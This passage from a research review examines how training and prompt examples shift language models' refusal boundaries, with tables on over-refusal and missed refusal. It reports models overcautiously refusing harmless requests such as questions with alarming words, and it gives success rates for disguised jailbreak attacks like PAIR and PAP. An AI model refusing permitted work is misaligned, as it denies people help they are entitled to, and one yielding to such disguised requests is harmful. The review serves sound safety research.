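| Over-refusals | 507 | 64 | −443 |
| Missed refusals | 125 | 189 | +64 |

A model that had only become less willing to refuse would also over-refuse less often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's sensitivity from their caution, allows a rough check. The check assumes that the model gives every request a harmfulness score and refuses those above a threshold, and that the scores of the harmful and harmless halves form two bell curves of equal width. The original refusal rates then imply that the curves were 1.84 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold until over-refusal fell to 4.16% would have reduced correct refusal to about 54%. The model still refused 87.72% of the harmful halves, which implies a separation of 2.89. On these assumptions, it had become much better at telling the halves apart.

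How the model told the harmless and harmful requests apart is less certain. In both pairs the study prints, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is a command. In one pair, the question is what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the command is to advocate that the force's conduct was malicious. A model could separate these by their opening words. The held-out pairs come from the same generator, so that shortcut would work on them too. A stricter test would include harmless commands, such as "Write a neutral summary of the policy", and harmful requests phrased as questions.

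When the researchers repeated three recipes with a second random seed, refusal of the harmless halves differed by up to 6.5 points between runs, far less than the beneficial drop of 28.8 points. Refusal of the harmful halves differed by up to 3.1 points, so the loss of 4.2 points could be partly noise, although a loss also appeared in two further comparisons.

### When the exchange is worthwhile

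Avoiding 443 over-refusals while adding 64 missed refusals is a ratio of about seven to one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is and on what share of requests are harmful. The test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but a real assistant usually receives many more harmless ones.

Let h be the share of requests near the boundary that are harmful, M the cost of a missed refusal and O the cost of an over-refusal. Adding the harmless halves changes the average cost per request by

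h × 0.0416 × M − (1 − h) × 0.2878 × O

The change is an improvement if this number is negative, which happens when M is less than 6.9 × (1 − h) ÷ h times O. The next table applies the measured rates to 100,000 requests near the boundary.

| Share that is harmful | Over-refusals avoided | Extra missed refusals | Worthwhile if a missed refusal costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,878 | 3,744 | 0.8 over-refusals |
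| 50% | 14,390 | 2,080 | 7 over-refusals |
| 10% | 25,902 | 416 | 62 over-refusals |
| 1% | 28,492 | 42 | 685 over-refusals |

The exchange looks good for political persuasion under most assumptions. A missed refusal produces one more partisan essay, which many people could write themselves, and some developers would not consider it an error. For a request that could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer might reasonably consider one missed refusal worse than 685 over-refusals. That developer would reject the same exchange even if only 1% of requests were harmful.

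The exchange rate also varies. The next table shows a similar comparison after twelve passes through the data, on Qwen3-8B and on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Both models had already been trained on general harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmless halves in training | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | XSTest harmless prompts refused |
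|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| R1-Distill 7B | No | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| R1-Distill 7B | Yes | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% |

Each extra missed refusal now came with about 17 fewer over-refusals for Qwen and 12 for the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model still refused more than a quarter of the harmless halves, so a developer can't assume that one model's final error rates will hold for another.

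### Different harmless examples prevent different over-refusals

The last column of that table barely changes. Harmless examples close to the boundary almost eliminated Qwen's over-refusal there, but had no effect on its refusal of harmless prompts with alarming words. General harmless prompts produced roughly the opposite pattern. In another run in *Safety for Whom?*, Qwen was trained on political refusals and general prompts with its own answers. It then refused only 3% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 31% of the harmless halves, so a developer who tested it only on XSTest would have missed the remaining over-refusal.

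This is the best experimental reason to treat closeness to the boundary and alarming wording separately, because training on one kind of harmless example gives little assurance that the model will handle the other kind correctly.

The researchers also tested harmless prompts that look risky. They generated 11,955 of them in 18 types, such as talk of liquidating assets in a venture-capital setting. These prompts reduced over-refusal on XSTest, but the paper is inconsistent about their effect on responses to harmful requests. Harmful responses became rarer than after training on refusals alone, according to the main text, but rose from near zero, according to a figure caption.

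The appendix supports the caption. A model trained only on refusals gave unsafe responses to about 0.2% of general harmful prompts, which left almost no room for improvement. That rate changed by about half a percentage point during a typical refusal-only run, and by about ten points in runs that included either risky-looking prompts or general prompts with the model's own answers. The appendix pools those two kinds of run, so it doesn't show how much of the rise the risky-looking prompts caused.

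With general harmless prompts in the training data, roughly 18% to 21% of responses were unsafe after twelve passes, not far below the original 26%. The refusal-only model had seemed safe against other kinds of harm mainly because the political refusals trained it to refuse almost anything that sounded risky. Once harmless examples stop refusals from spreading this way, a developer has to supply refusals for each kind of harm that matters.

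### Swapping one set of risky-looking prompts for another

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, kept the harmful examples the same and changed only the source of the harmless examples that look risky. They generated their own set with an evolutionary search, in which GPT-4o rewrites a prompt by adding controversial context, sensitive words or extreme emotion, and combines the most successful versions. A judge discards anything harmful, and the search favours prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refuses with the most confidence. One resulting prompt is a request for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode" with flavour.

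They then fine-tuned the chat version of the same model on TRIDENT-Core, a collection of harmful prompts with safe responses, plus one of four harmless sets. The table shows refusal rates judged by GPT. SGTest contains harmless prompts that reflect sensitivities in Singapore, and JailbreakV contains disguised harmful requests.

| Training data | XSTest, harmless | SGTest, harmless | EvoRefuse test, harmless | JailbreakV, harmful |
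|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 10% | 15% | 66% | 60% |
| Harmful only | 55% | 54% | 98% | 81% |
| Harmful + OR-Bench | 10% | 17% | 44% | 70% |
| Harmful + PHTest | 10% | 14% | 41% | 73% |
| Harmful + PromptAgent | 9% | 12% | 48% | 74% |
| Harmful + EvoRefuse | 7% | 9% | 25% | 74% |

Including risky-looking harmless prompts in training reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 55% to 10% or less, whichever of the four sets they came from. The choice of set mattered much less there, with only three points, or about eight prompts, between the best and the worst. EvoRefuse had a clear lead only on its own test, where the same method produced the training and test prompts. Models trained with any of the four sets refused fewer JailbreakV prompts than a model trained on harmful prompts alone.

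Wu and colleagues chose prompts that a model strongly refuses, so they are well on the wrong side of that model's own boundary. They may still be far from the policy's boundary, as the cake recipe is. The harmless sets may also differ in size and answer style, so even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of prompt type.

The training method can matter as much as the prompts. When Wu and colleagues used their examples for preference training, with the helpful answer preferred over a refusal, over-refusal on SGTest fell from 9% to 6%, but refusal of JailbreakV's harmful prompts also fell, from 74% to 67%.

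### A small mixed set against large ones

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a training set of only 2,400 examples, called Less is Safer (LIS). Half are harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, a companion to TRIDENT-Core, and half are harmless prompts from OR-Bench that a language model has rewritten to look riskier.

The rewriting runs in a loop. A generator proposes a prompt, and a guard classifier checks whether it looks unsafe. If the prompt looks safe, the generator makes it more alarming. If it looks unsafe, a judge checks whether it is really harmful, and if it is, the generator softens it. In one case the judge rejected a request to track a public official's private schedule, then accepted one about monitoring the official's upcoming public appearances. The loop keeps only the harmless prompt, even though the two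 would make a good boundary pair, and LIS takes its harmful half from elsewhere.

Li and colleagues compared LIS with the full TRIDENT sets and with WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 examples that also contains harmful and harmless prompts. They fine-tuned two models on each set with the same settings. The table gives averages across six tests for unsafe responses and five for over-refusal.

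| Training set | Examples | Llama 3.1: unsafe | Llama 3.1: over-refusal | Qwen 3.5: unsafe | Qwen 3.5: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |

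The TRIDENT sets contain no harmless examples designed to prevent over-refusal, which probably explains most of LIS's lead over them. The difference in dataset size seems to matter little, since training Llama 3.1 on a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge produced an over-refusal rate of 52%, about the same as training it on all 19,000. WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison because it has both harmful and harmless examples, and LIS did better than it on every average in the table.

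That lead depends partly on FalseReject, one of the five over-refusal tests. Li and colleagues also modelled their loop and their prompts for the language models on it. The Llama model refused 10.5% of FalseReject's prompts after training on LIS and 48.7% after training on all of WildJailbreak. Without that test, WildJailbreak does better on Llama, with average over-refusal of 23.5% against 32.0% for LIS. On XSTest alone, the rates are 6.4% for WildJailbreak and 34.8% for LIS. On Qwen 3.5, LIS keeps its lead without FalseReject, at 17.6% to 21.5%. Li and colleagues tuned the training settings on LIS-sized data, which may have put the larger sets at a disadvantage.

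They summarise each result with an F1 score, which combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On this score, LIS beats the whole of WildJailbreak by 82.3 to 79.4 on Llama 3.1, but it trails by 79.5 to 82.4 when FalseReject is left out. Li and colleagues follow WildJailbreak in defining "precision" as 100% minus the average over-refusal rate, which statisticians call specificity. Precision normally means the share of refused requests that are really harmful, so it depends on how common harmful requests are.

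Li and colleagues report a precision of 72% for LIS on Llama 3.1. If every safe response to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal, its ordinary precision would be 78% on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but about 3% if only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, because nearly all refusals would then be over-refusals. The figure in actual use should be higher than 3%, since ordinary users rarely send harmless prompts as provocative as the ones tested, but the published score doesn't estimate it.

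### Each half on its own

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,400 and changed the mixture. This removes the difference in dataset size that affects most comparisons of this kind.

| 2,400 training examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 2.1% | 56.5% | 41.4 points |
| All risky-looking harmless | 27.4% | 18.1% | 54.5 points |
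| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% | 67.9 points |

J is 100 minus the sum of the two error rates. Replacing half of the harmful examples with harmless ones reduced over-refusal by about 29 points and raised unsafe responses by about two points, so the second 1,200 harmful examples added very little safety for this model.

A modest number of harmless examples may greatly reduce over-refusal. To choose the mixture, Li and colleagues started with 1,200 harmful examples and measured over-refusal on 500 new prompts from their own rewriting loop. The rate fell from 12.0% to 4.0% when they added 600 harmless examples, and to 1.4% when they added 1,200. Unsafe responses stayed between 0.9% and 1.5%. The pattern is more useful than the exact rates because the new prompts came from the same process as the training examples, and models made far more errors on the public tests.

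Li and colleagues interpret LIS as teaching the boundary, because a model trained on both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look risky has to classify each one by what the user is actually asking for. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how close any example is to the boundary. One harmful prompt they show as a good choice is a question about which legal loopholes could protect someone's fraudulent corporate activities, and few people would find it hard to classify. Changing the mixture tests the value of having both labels, but not the value of close cases.

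### Typical or varied harmful examples

Of these experiments, Li and colleagues' comparison of ways to choose 1,200 harmful examples from TRIDENT-Core comes closest to testing prototypes. One method clusters the prompts by meaning and takes representatives of each cluster, which resembles choosing typical examples.

Their preferred method aims to cover as many kinds of risk as possible. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal state into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme such as biological weapons. A feature counts as safety-related if it is active more often in harmful prompts than in ordinary ones. The method then builds the set one prompt at a time, each time taking the prompt with the highest value of

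safety features not yet covered ÷ number of words

Dividing by the number of words stops the method from favouring long prompts, which activate more features because they contain more text. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1, and the last column covers two tests that disguise harmful requests.

| How the 1,200 were chosen | Unsafe responses, six tests | Unsafe responses, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
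| Least coverage of risks | 13.2% | 24.1% |
| Random | 13.1% | 22.0% |
| Cluster representatives | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| Most coverage, ignoring length | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Most coverage per word | 8.9% | 13.7% |

Representative examples were only about a point better than random ones, while varied examples were about four points better. Most of the improvement came from disguised requests, where unsafe responses fell from 22.0% to 13.7%. Even random examples left few unsafe responses to undisguised requests, so choosing better examples could prevent fewer of them.

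The result favours variety over typicality, but Li and colleagues report only unsafe responses for this comparison, so the varied examples might also have caused more over-refusal. They also picked training settings that made the differences between sets easy to see, so a developer using other settings might find smaller differences. Most importantly, how typical a harmful prompt is of its cluster doesn't determine how far it is from the refusal boundary. For example, a request for an obscure poison is unusual, but it is still a clear case for refusal.

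### What the responses teach

Changing the prompts usually changes the responses too, and the responses can have a surprisingly strong effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on 12,000 ordinary examples, with or without 1,300 more from FalseReject. The added prompts are all supposed to be harmless. Their responses follow a fixed pattern of identifying a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, helping with the safe one, and warning about the other.

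Adding the extra data to a general mixture of ordinary examples raised the share of FalseReject's test prompts to which Llama 3 8B gave useful responses from 57.4% to 98.8%. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the rate rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. That subset comes from another source, so the smaller gain is a better guide to how the training would work on unfamiliar requests.

The same model learned the opposite lesson from ordinary examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning. It already gave useful responses to over 97% of the harmless prompts in both tests, but it responded safely to only 17% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. After training on 1,300 supposedly harmless prompts, it responded safely to all the AdvBench requests. The prompts were labeled as ones to answer, but the model learned what to avoid from the reasoning in the responses. A harmless example can therefore make a model refuse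 more, depending on what its response contains.

The harmless half of LIS contains similar responses, which may help explain why training on it alone still left 73% of responses to harmful prompts safe. But the LIS model's responses can be less helpful than the over-refusal rates suggest. When asked how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game, the model gave some advice about the game, then added, "I cannot provide instructions on how to physically destroy a city". The judge counted this as answering the question, but Röttger and colleagues' category of partial refusal seems to fit better.

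The source of the answers to ordinary harmless prompts also affects over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* kept these prompts almost identical but replaced another model's answers with Qwen's own, after checking that Qwen had not refused. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with one set of refusals and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another, while unsafe responses increased modestly. The drops were larger than the effect Wu and colleagues found on XSTest when they swapped one set of risky-looking prompts for another. Part of the difference may come from the check for refusals, which the original answers had not gone through.

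### Distance from the boundary remains untested

None of these papers reports an experiment that changes only the examples' distance from the refusal boundary. The table lists the main comparisons and what else could explain their results.

| Comparison | What the researchers changed | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Number of refusals | More refusals also means a larger share of them |
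| *Safety for Whom?* | Whether training included the harmless halves | About 5,000 more examples, and a loss that preserves old behaviour |
| Wu and colleagues | Source of the risky-looking harmless prompts | Style of the answers and possibly the number of prompts |
| Li and colleagues, halves | Share of harmful and harmless examples | The two halves have very different responses |
| Li and colleagues, selection | Typical or varied harmful prompts | Prompt length and topic changed as well |
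| Zhang and colleagues | Whether training included FalseReject | 1,300 more examples with a new style of response |

Most of the results also come from a single training run, and most of the labels come from other language models. Li and colleagues report only one human check, in which a single annotator judged 91% of 200 rewritten prompts suitable. If much of the remaining 9% is harmful, the model learns to answer some requests it should refuse.

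Pan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of distance from the boundary. They compared harmless prompts near a model's own refusal boundary with random harmless prompts and found an advantage of about one point for the near-boundary prompts. But they chose those prompts by the model's tendency to refuse them rather than by closeness to the policy's boundary, and they did not make the same comparison for harmful prompts.

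The data for a proper test may already exist. *Safety for Whom?* has 36,883 harmful examples, and based on the generator's stated proportions, nearly 15,000 should be clear and nearly 15,000 borderline. The study doesn't report results for the two groups separately. Researchers could train one model on 2,000 clear cases, another on 2,000 borderline ones and a third on 1,000 of each. All three would use the same harmless examples, source of refusals and loss function. People would need to check the labels first, since they may disagree with the generator about which cases are borderline. Researchers should test each model on clear and borderline requests separately, and train each several times, because changing only the random seed moved over-refusal on XSTest by as much as eight points.

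## Prompting experiments that vary the examples

Researchers can change the examples in a prompt in minutes, so comparing sets of examples is much faster than with fine-tuning. Most of these experiments ask a model to label content, such as comments or social media posts, as a guard classifier does. An assistant's decision about whether to help someone also depends on its refusal training, so results from labelling may not hold for refusals. The labelling counterpart of over-refusal is *over-flagging*, or marking acceptable content as a violation.

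### One extreme example

In an early experiment at Google, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues gave a language model a policy on toxic comments and a few labelled examples, then had it classify 5,000 more comments (*Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision*, 2023). It flagged 1,441 of them. When they added one more toxic example, an insult containing a homophobic slur, the number of flags fell to 1,166.

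An ordinary classifier usually predicts a class more often after seeing more examples of it. Mittal and colleagues concluded that a prompted model instead treats its examples as typical of the category, so an extreme example narrows the category to extreme cases. They call such examples "exemplars", but the exemplar account from psychology predicts the opposite, because another stored violation can only make new comments look more like violations. The drop in comments labeled as violations fits a learner that compares each comment with an average violation, since the example containing a slur made that average more extreme. If refusals work the same way, a prompt full of requests for forged ballots could make an assistant more likely to write a friendly reminder that gives the wrong election date.

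One test is weak support for this reading. Mittal and colleagues didn't try a mild violation or a harmless comment in the same place, so other additions might have had a similar effect. They also don't report how many of the 275 lost flags were correct. The counts are also hard to reconcile with their other results. Half of the test comments were toxic, and the accuracy they report for their standard prompt on a 540-billion-parameter model implies about 2,350 flags, so the extreme-example test probably used another model or another sample.

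A second comparison in the same paper shows that examples don't always narrow a category. Adding the original examples to the written policy raised the share of toxic comments that the model caught from 73.1% to 77.4%, and lowered its accuracy on acceptable comments from 87.0% to 83.5%. The model flagged more comments when given ordinary examples and fewer when given an extreme one, as Mittal and colleagues' interpretation predicts, but two comparisons aren't enough to establish that interpretation.

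### Typical, random and similar examples

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested typical examples more thoroughly. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under Bluesky's rules to create a test collection called ModerationBench. It contains 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had flagged, 1,000 unflagged posts that closely resemble flagged ones, and 1,000 from verified organisations.

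Ten models received prompts containing short definitions of nine kinds of violation, including pornography, threats and rudeness, with ten flagged posts for each kind and ten safe posts. Only the method of choosing the examples changed. The last column gives the share of acceptable random posts that the models flagged, across all ten.

| Examples | How the researchers chose them | Acceptable posts flagged |
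|---|---|---|
| Random | Any ten flagged posts per label | 17.2% |
| Prototypical | The ten closest to the average post with that label | 13.6% |
| Most similar | The ten closest to the post under review | 28.7% |

Most models performed best with prototypical examples. With the most similar examples, they flagged far too many posts, especially for rudeness, where wrong flags rose from 523 to 1,247. Llama 4 flagged 23.1% of all random posts with prototypical examples and 49.2% with the most similar ones. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below 6% in every condition.

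Majumdar and colleagues also tested the models with Bluesky's full written policy, about 3,000 words, and no examples. The next table shows results for the random posts. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the model found.

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 | Violations found | Acceptable posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
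| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Prototypical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 16 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 | Prototypical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 22 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 | Prototypical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 21 | 56 |
| Bluesky's own service | Not applicable | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

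The last two columns are reconstructed from the published rates. The paper gives the violation rate among the random posts as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another. The recall figures fit the lower rate, which corresponds to 24 violations rather than 27.

For Gemini, the difference between 0.59 and 0.60 is due to one wrongly flagged post. For Gemma and GPT-5.6, switching from the policy to examples found six or seven more violations but wrongly flagged about 25 more posts. These changes roughly cancel out in F1. Youden's J, however, is 22 points higher with the examples for Gemma and 27 points higher for GPT-5.6, because 25 posts are a tiny share of the more than 900 acceptable ones. As with the political boundary pairs, the better choice depends on how serious each kind of error is.

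The examples also made labelling slower and more expensive, partly because many contained images. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with prototypical examples than with the written policy. Labelling the whole collection cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6 (about $2,000 instead of $63). In the example experiments, Google's input filter blocked 11.4% of the prompts to Gemini about flagged posts, but it blocked at most 0.7% when the prompt contained only written instructions.

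### Why the most similar examples did badly

With only 24 violations, a measured recall of 67% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 82%. The annotators also initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than they finally labeled as violations. The evidence on over-flagging is much firmer because it comes from over 900 acceptable posts and ten models, and the over-flagging rate doubled.

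Incorrect labels may explain part of the prototypical examples' advantage. When Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had flagged, they upheld 83.7% of the flags. At that rate, about 15 of the 90 posts labelled as violations in a random set of examples would be acceptable. Posts close to the average for their label may be mislabelled less often. If so, the prototypical set had more accurate labels as well as more typical posts. The experiments on idealised training have the same problem.

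The procedure complicates the comparison with written policy. The examples were too long to give the eight open-weight models all at once, so these models judged each post in three rounds, one for each group of labels. A post counted as a violation if any round flagged it. If each round independently flagged 5% of acceptable posts by mistake, the combined rate would be 14%. The written-policy condition needed only one round. The extra rounds can't explain the differences between the three sets of examples, because the procedure was the same for all of them.

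The choice of safe examples may matter most. They all came from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies. In the most-similar condition, the researchers chose the safe posts from this pool that were closest to the post under review. Suppose someone posts "This damn printer has eaten my homework". The most similar flagged posts will probably contain swearing, while even the closest posts from a university probably won't. If so, every example with a swear word carries a violation label, and the model may well treat swearing itself as the violation.

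On this interpretation, the models over-flagged because they saw close examples from only one side of the boundary. No condition supplied acceptable posts near the boundary, so the experiment doesn't show that boundary pairs would do badly. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is compatible with their suggestion that the similar examples led models to match superficial words and images.

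The written policy's detailed rules allow crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group. In the experiments without examples, adding detailed rules to the short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. A written exception may therefore have some of the same effect as an acceptable example near the boundary. Majumdar and colleagues left the detailed rules out of the prompts with examples to save space, so they did not test the two together.

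The unflagged posts that resembled flagged ones provide a harder test, since about a third of them broke the rules. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 11% of the acceptable ones, whether it was given the written policy or prototypical examples. The other two models made more of these errors with prototypical examples than with the written policy. The rate was about 22% compared with 16% for Gemma 4, and about 30% compared with 18% for GPT-5.6.

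### Similar examples with both labels

*Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could classify YouTube videos as harmful or harmless from their titles. The models were more accurate with similar examples than with none. GPT-4o mini was right about 69% of the time without examples and 78% of the time with eight examples selected to match the main aspects of each title. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 70% to 78% with 14 examples.

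These examples came from a collection that contained both harmful and harmless videos, so a title about gambling could bring up examples with either label. That fits the one-sided explanation for ModerationBench. However, the main comparison is between similar examples and no examples, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from similarity. Half of the test videos were harmful, so overall accuracy on this set is weak evidence about over-flagging in ordinary traffic.

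Bonagiri and colleagues also tried prompts with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. This generally lowered accuracy compared with choosing examples by similarity alone. The mix of labels among similar cases may be informative, since a title whose closest matches are mostly harmful is more likely to be harmful. A developer who adds exactly one harmless twin for every harmful example removes that clue, but the twins may help more than the clue does if the model has been relying on alarming words.

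### Choosing examples by uncertainty

The active-learning question of which cases to label also arises for prompts, which hold fewer examples than a training set. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of choosing 16 examples, using 15 models and 24 tasks. Examples similar to the test item worked best, and varied examples came second. Examples the model was uncertain about, which often do well in conventional active learning, came last. On classification tasks, a 124-million-parameter model given similar examples did better on average than a 20-billion-parameter model given random ones.

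This result may not count against borderline examples, because Margatina and colleagues measured uncertainty by the *perplexity* of each example's text without its label. Perplexity is high when a model predicts a text poorly. An oddly worded question about polling hours could have high perplexity and still be far from the refusal boundary, while the friendly reminder with the wrong date would probably have low perplexity. Unlike the smaller models, their largest GPT-style model also did better with the most uncertain examples than with the least uncertain ones. Every model they tested is far weaker than current ones, so even the result for high-perplexity text may no longer hold.

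Gao (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, used a measure closer to the boundary. For each test item, the method finds the two labels that the model has most trouble choosing between, then looks for similar labelled examples. As *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* (2024) explains, it keeps an example only if three conditions hold:

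1. Its correct label is one of the two.
2. The model classified it wrongly.
3. The model's wrong answer was also one of the two.

On three text classification tasks, these examples helped more than examples chosen for similarity alone. When the only labels are "refuse" and "answer", the first and third conditions always hold, so the method amounts to showing the model similar requests that it previously got wrong, with the correct labels. For example, if a model had wrongly refused a question about attacking an opponent's record, the prompt would include that question, labeled "answer", when a user asked about attacking the mayor's record.

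A newer method, *EdgeLM* (2026), applies a related idea to predictions from tabular data. It retrieves examples near a local boundary between classes, along with evidence of the deployed model's errors. Neither method has been shown to reduce over-refusal, but both can supply close examples from each side of the boundary, which the safe posts in ModerationBench could not.

### Irregular boundaries

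Researchers can map the boundary that a set of examples produces if the task is simple enough. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models pairs of numbers, each representing a point on a plane, with arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". They then asked the models to label every point on a 50-by-50 grid, which took 2,500 queries per map.

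The maps were fragmented, with patches of one label inside the other's region, even when a straight line separated the two classes and the prompt contained 128 examples. This happened with GPT-4o as well as with smaller models. More examples raised accuracy but didn't make the boundary smooth. Shuffling the same 32 examples moved Llama 3 8B's boundary, and renaming the labels also changed its predictions.

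These effects make single prompts an unreliable test of which examples work best. If a researcher compares one set of clear examples with one set of borderline examples, the order of the examples could produce the difference. A fair comparison would shuffle each set several times and average the results. Mittal and colleagues did not run this check on their extreme example.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether uncertain examples help, this time measuring uncertainty by the probabilities of the two labels. They started with 32 examples and repeatedly added the points the model was least sure about, keeping them spaced apart. An accurate classifier supplied the labels. With 256 examples in the prompt, this method produced a smoother boundary and higher accuracy than adding random points.

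This is the clearest evidence here that close examples can help in a prompt. It agrees with the active-learning results in which typical examples work best first and uncertain ones later. It doesn't show how many clear examples an assistant needs before close ones become useful, because a model starts with no information about what "Foo" means but has already learned a lot about fraud in training.

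### Written rules and examples together

A few examples may add little to a prompt that already contains written rules. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) gave models the rules of five Reddit communities and added two or four randomly chosen examples. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini improved by less than 4% or got worse. Command R+, another large model, usually improved by at least 4% but still trailed GPT-4o in most cases. Going from two examples to four changed GPT-4o mini's score by 1 to 8 points, so results from this few random examples are unstable.

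The reverse also seems to hold. Bonagiri and colleagues added definitions of each kind of harm to their prompts, which improved results by at most 0.37%. Mittal and colleagues' examples raised average accuracy on toxic and acceptable comments by only 0.4 points over the written policy alone. Rules and examples probably convey much of the same information, at least when the examples are not chosen to settle cases the rules leave unclear.

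Rules also have limits. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to read a policy and list every rule that a conversation violated. GPT-5.5 gave exactly the right list for 54.0% of conversations when the rules applied independently, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also relied on invented concepts.

An exact match is hard to achieve because each policy has about 20 rules. A model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right about 54% of the time. On the same assumption, the two lower results correspond to about 95% and 90% per rule. Even so, exceptions and unfamiliar concepts are harder than simple prohibitions, so they would be sensible places to add examples, though SafePyramid doesn't test whether that works.

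### Examples in an assistant's prompt

There is less evidence on refusals. *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (Ray and Bhalani, 2024) found that Llama 2 70B fully or partly refused 149 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Placing examples of good responses before the question removed 90% of these refusals. The examples usually worked for other prompts of the same type, such as questions about violence in video games.

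That is a large reduction, but Ray and Bhalani left missed refusals out of their main results, so the examples may have made Llama more willing to answer anything. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) also tested a prompt containing a harmless question with alarming words, and measured refusals only on harmless questions. Examples in a prompt can move the refusal rates for harmless and harmful questions together, as in the defence that Cui and colleagues tested.

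The wording of the refusals also matters, as it does in fine-tuning. *Refuse without Refusal* used a prompt with three ordinary examples and two safety examples, and varied the wording of the refusals in the safety examples. Models refused fewer harmless prompts when these refusals gave only the reasons for declining than when they included a stock refusal statement.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared rules with examples in an assistant's prompt. One prompt had the model reason through a long set of safety rules. The other replaced most of the rules with a short general instruction and illustrative cases. The table shows how often two methods of disguising harmful requests, PAIR and PAP, succeeded.

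| Model | Attack | No added guidance | Long rules | Short rule with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAP | 19% | 62% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B | PAIR | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | PAP | 39% | 51% | 39% |
| Deepthought 8B | PAIR | 84% | 56% | 48% |
| Deepthought 8B | PAP | 49% | 27% | 20% |

Cases did better than long rules in every row. But the smaller Llama model complied with disguised requests far more often with either kind of guidance than with no guidance. Only Deepthought, a model trained to reason before answering, clearly benefited from both. Jin and colleagues also made the rules much shorter in the version with cases, so its lead over the long rules may come from the shorter rules rather than the cases.

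The long rules made all three models less helpful on XSTest's harmless prompts. Jin and colleagues suggest that such rules draw attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. In ModerationBench, by contrast, detailed rules reduced over-flagging. This may be because Bluesky's rules spell out what is acceptable as well as what isn't, or because the Bluesky models only had to label posts, whereas the models tested on XSTest had to decide whether to respond.

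None of these studies put boundary pairs in an assistant's prompt and measured both over-refusals and missed refusals. The nearest is *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which used close examples to write test requests. The researchers wanted GPT-5.6 to produce requests that Claude Opus 5 would decline at least once in four attempts. When they described the kind of request they wanted, 10.0% of the results were usable. When they instead supplied one list of requests Claude had declined and another of requests it had always answered, 70.0% of the results were usable.

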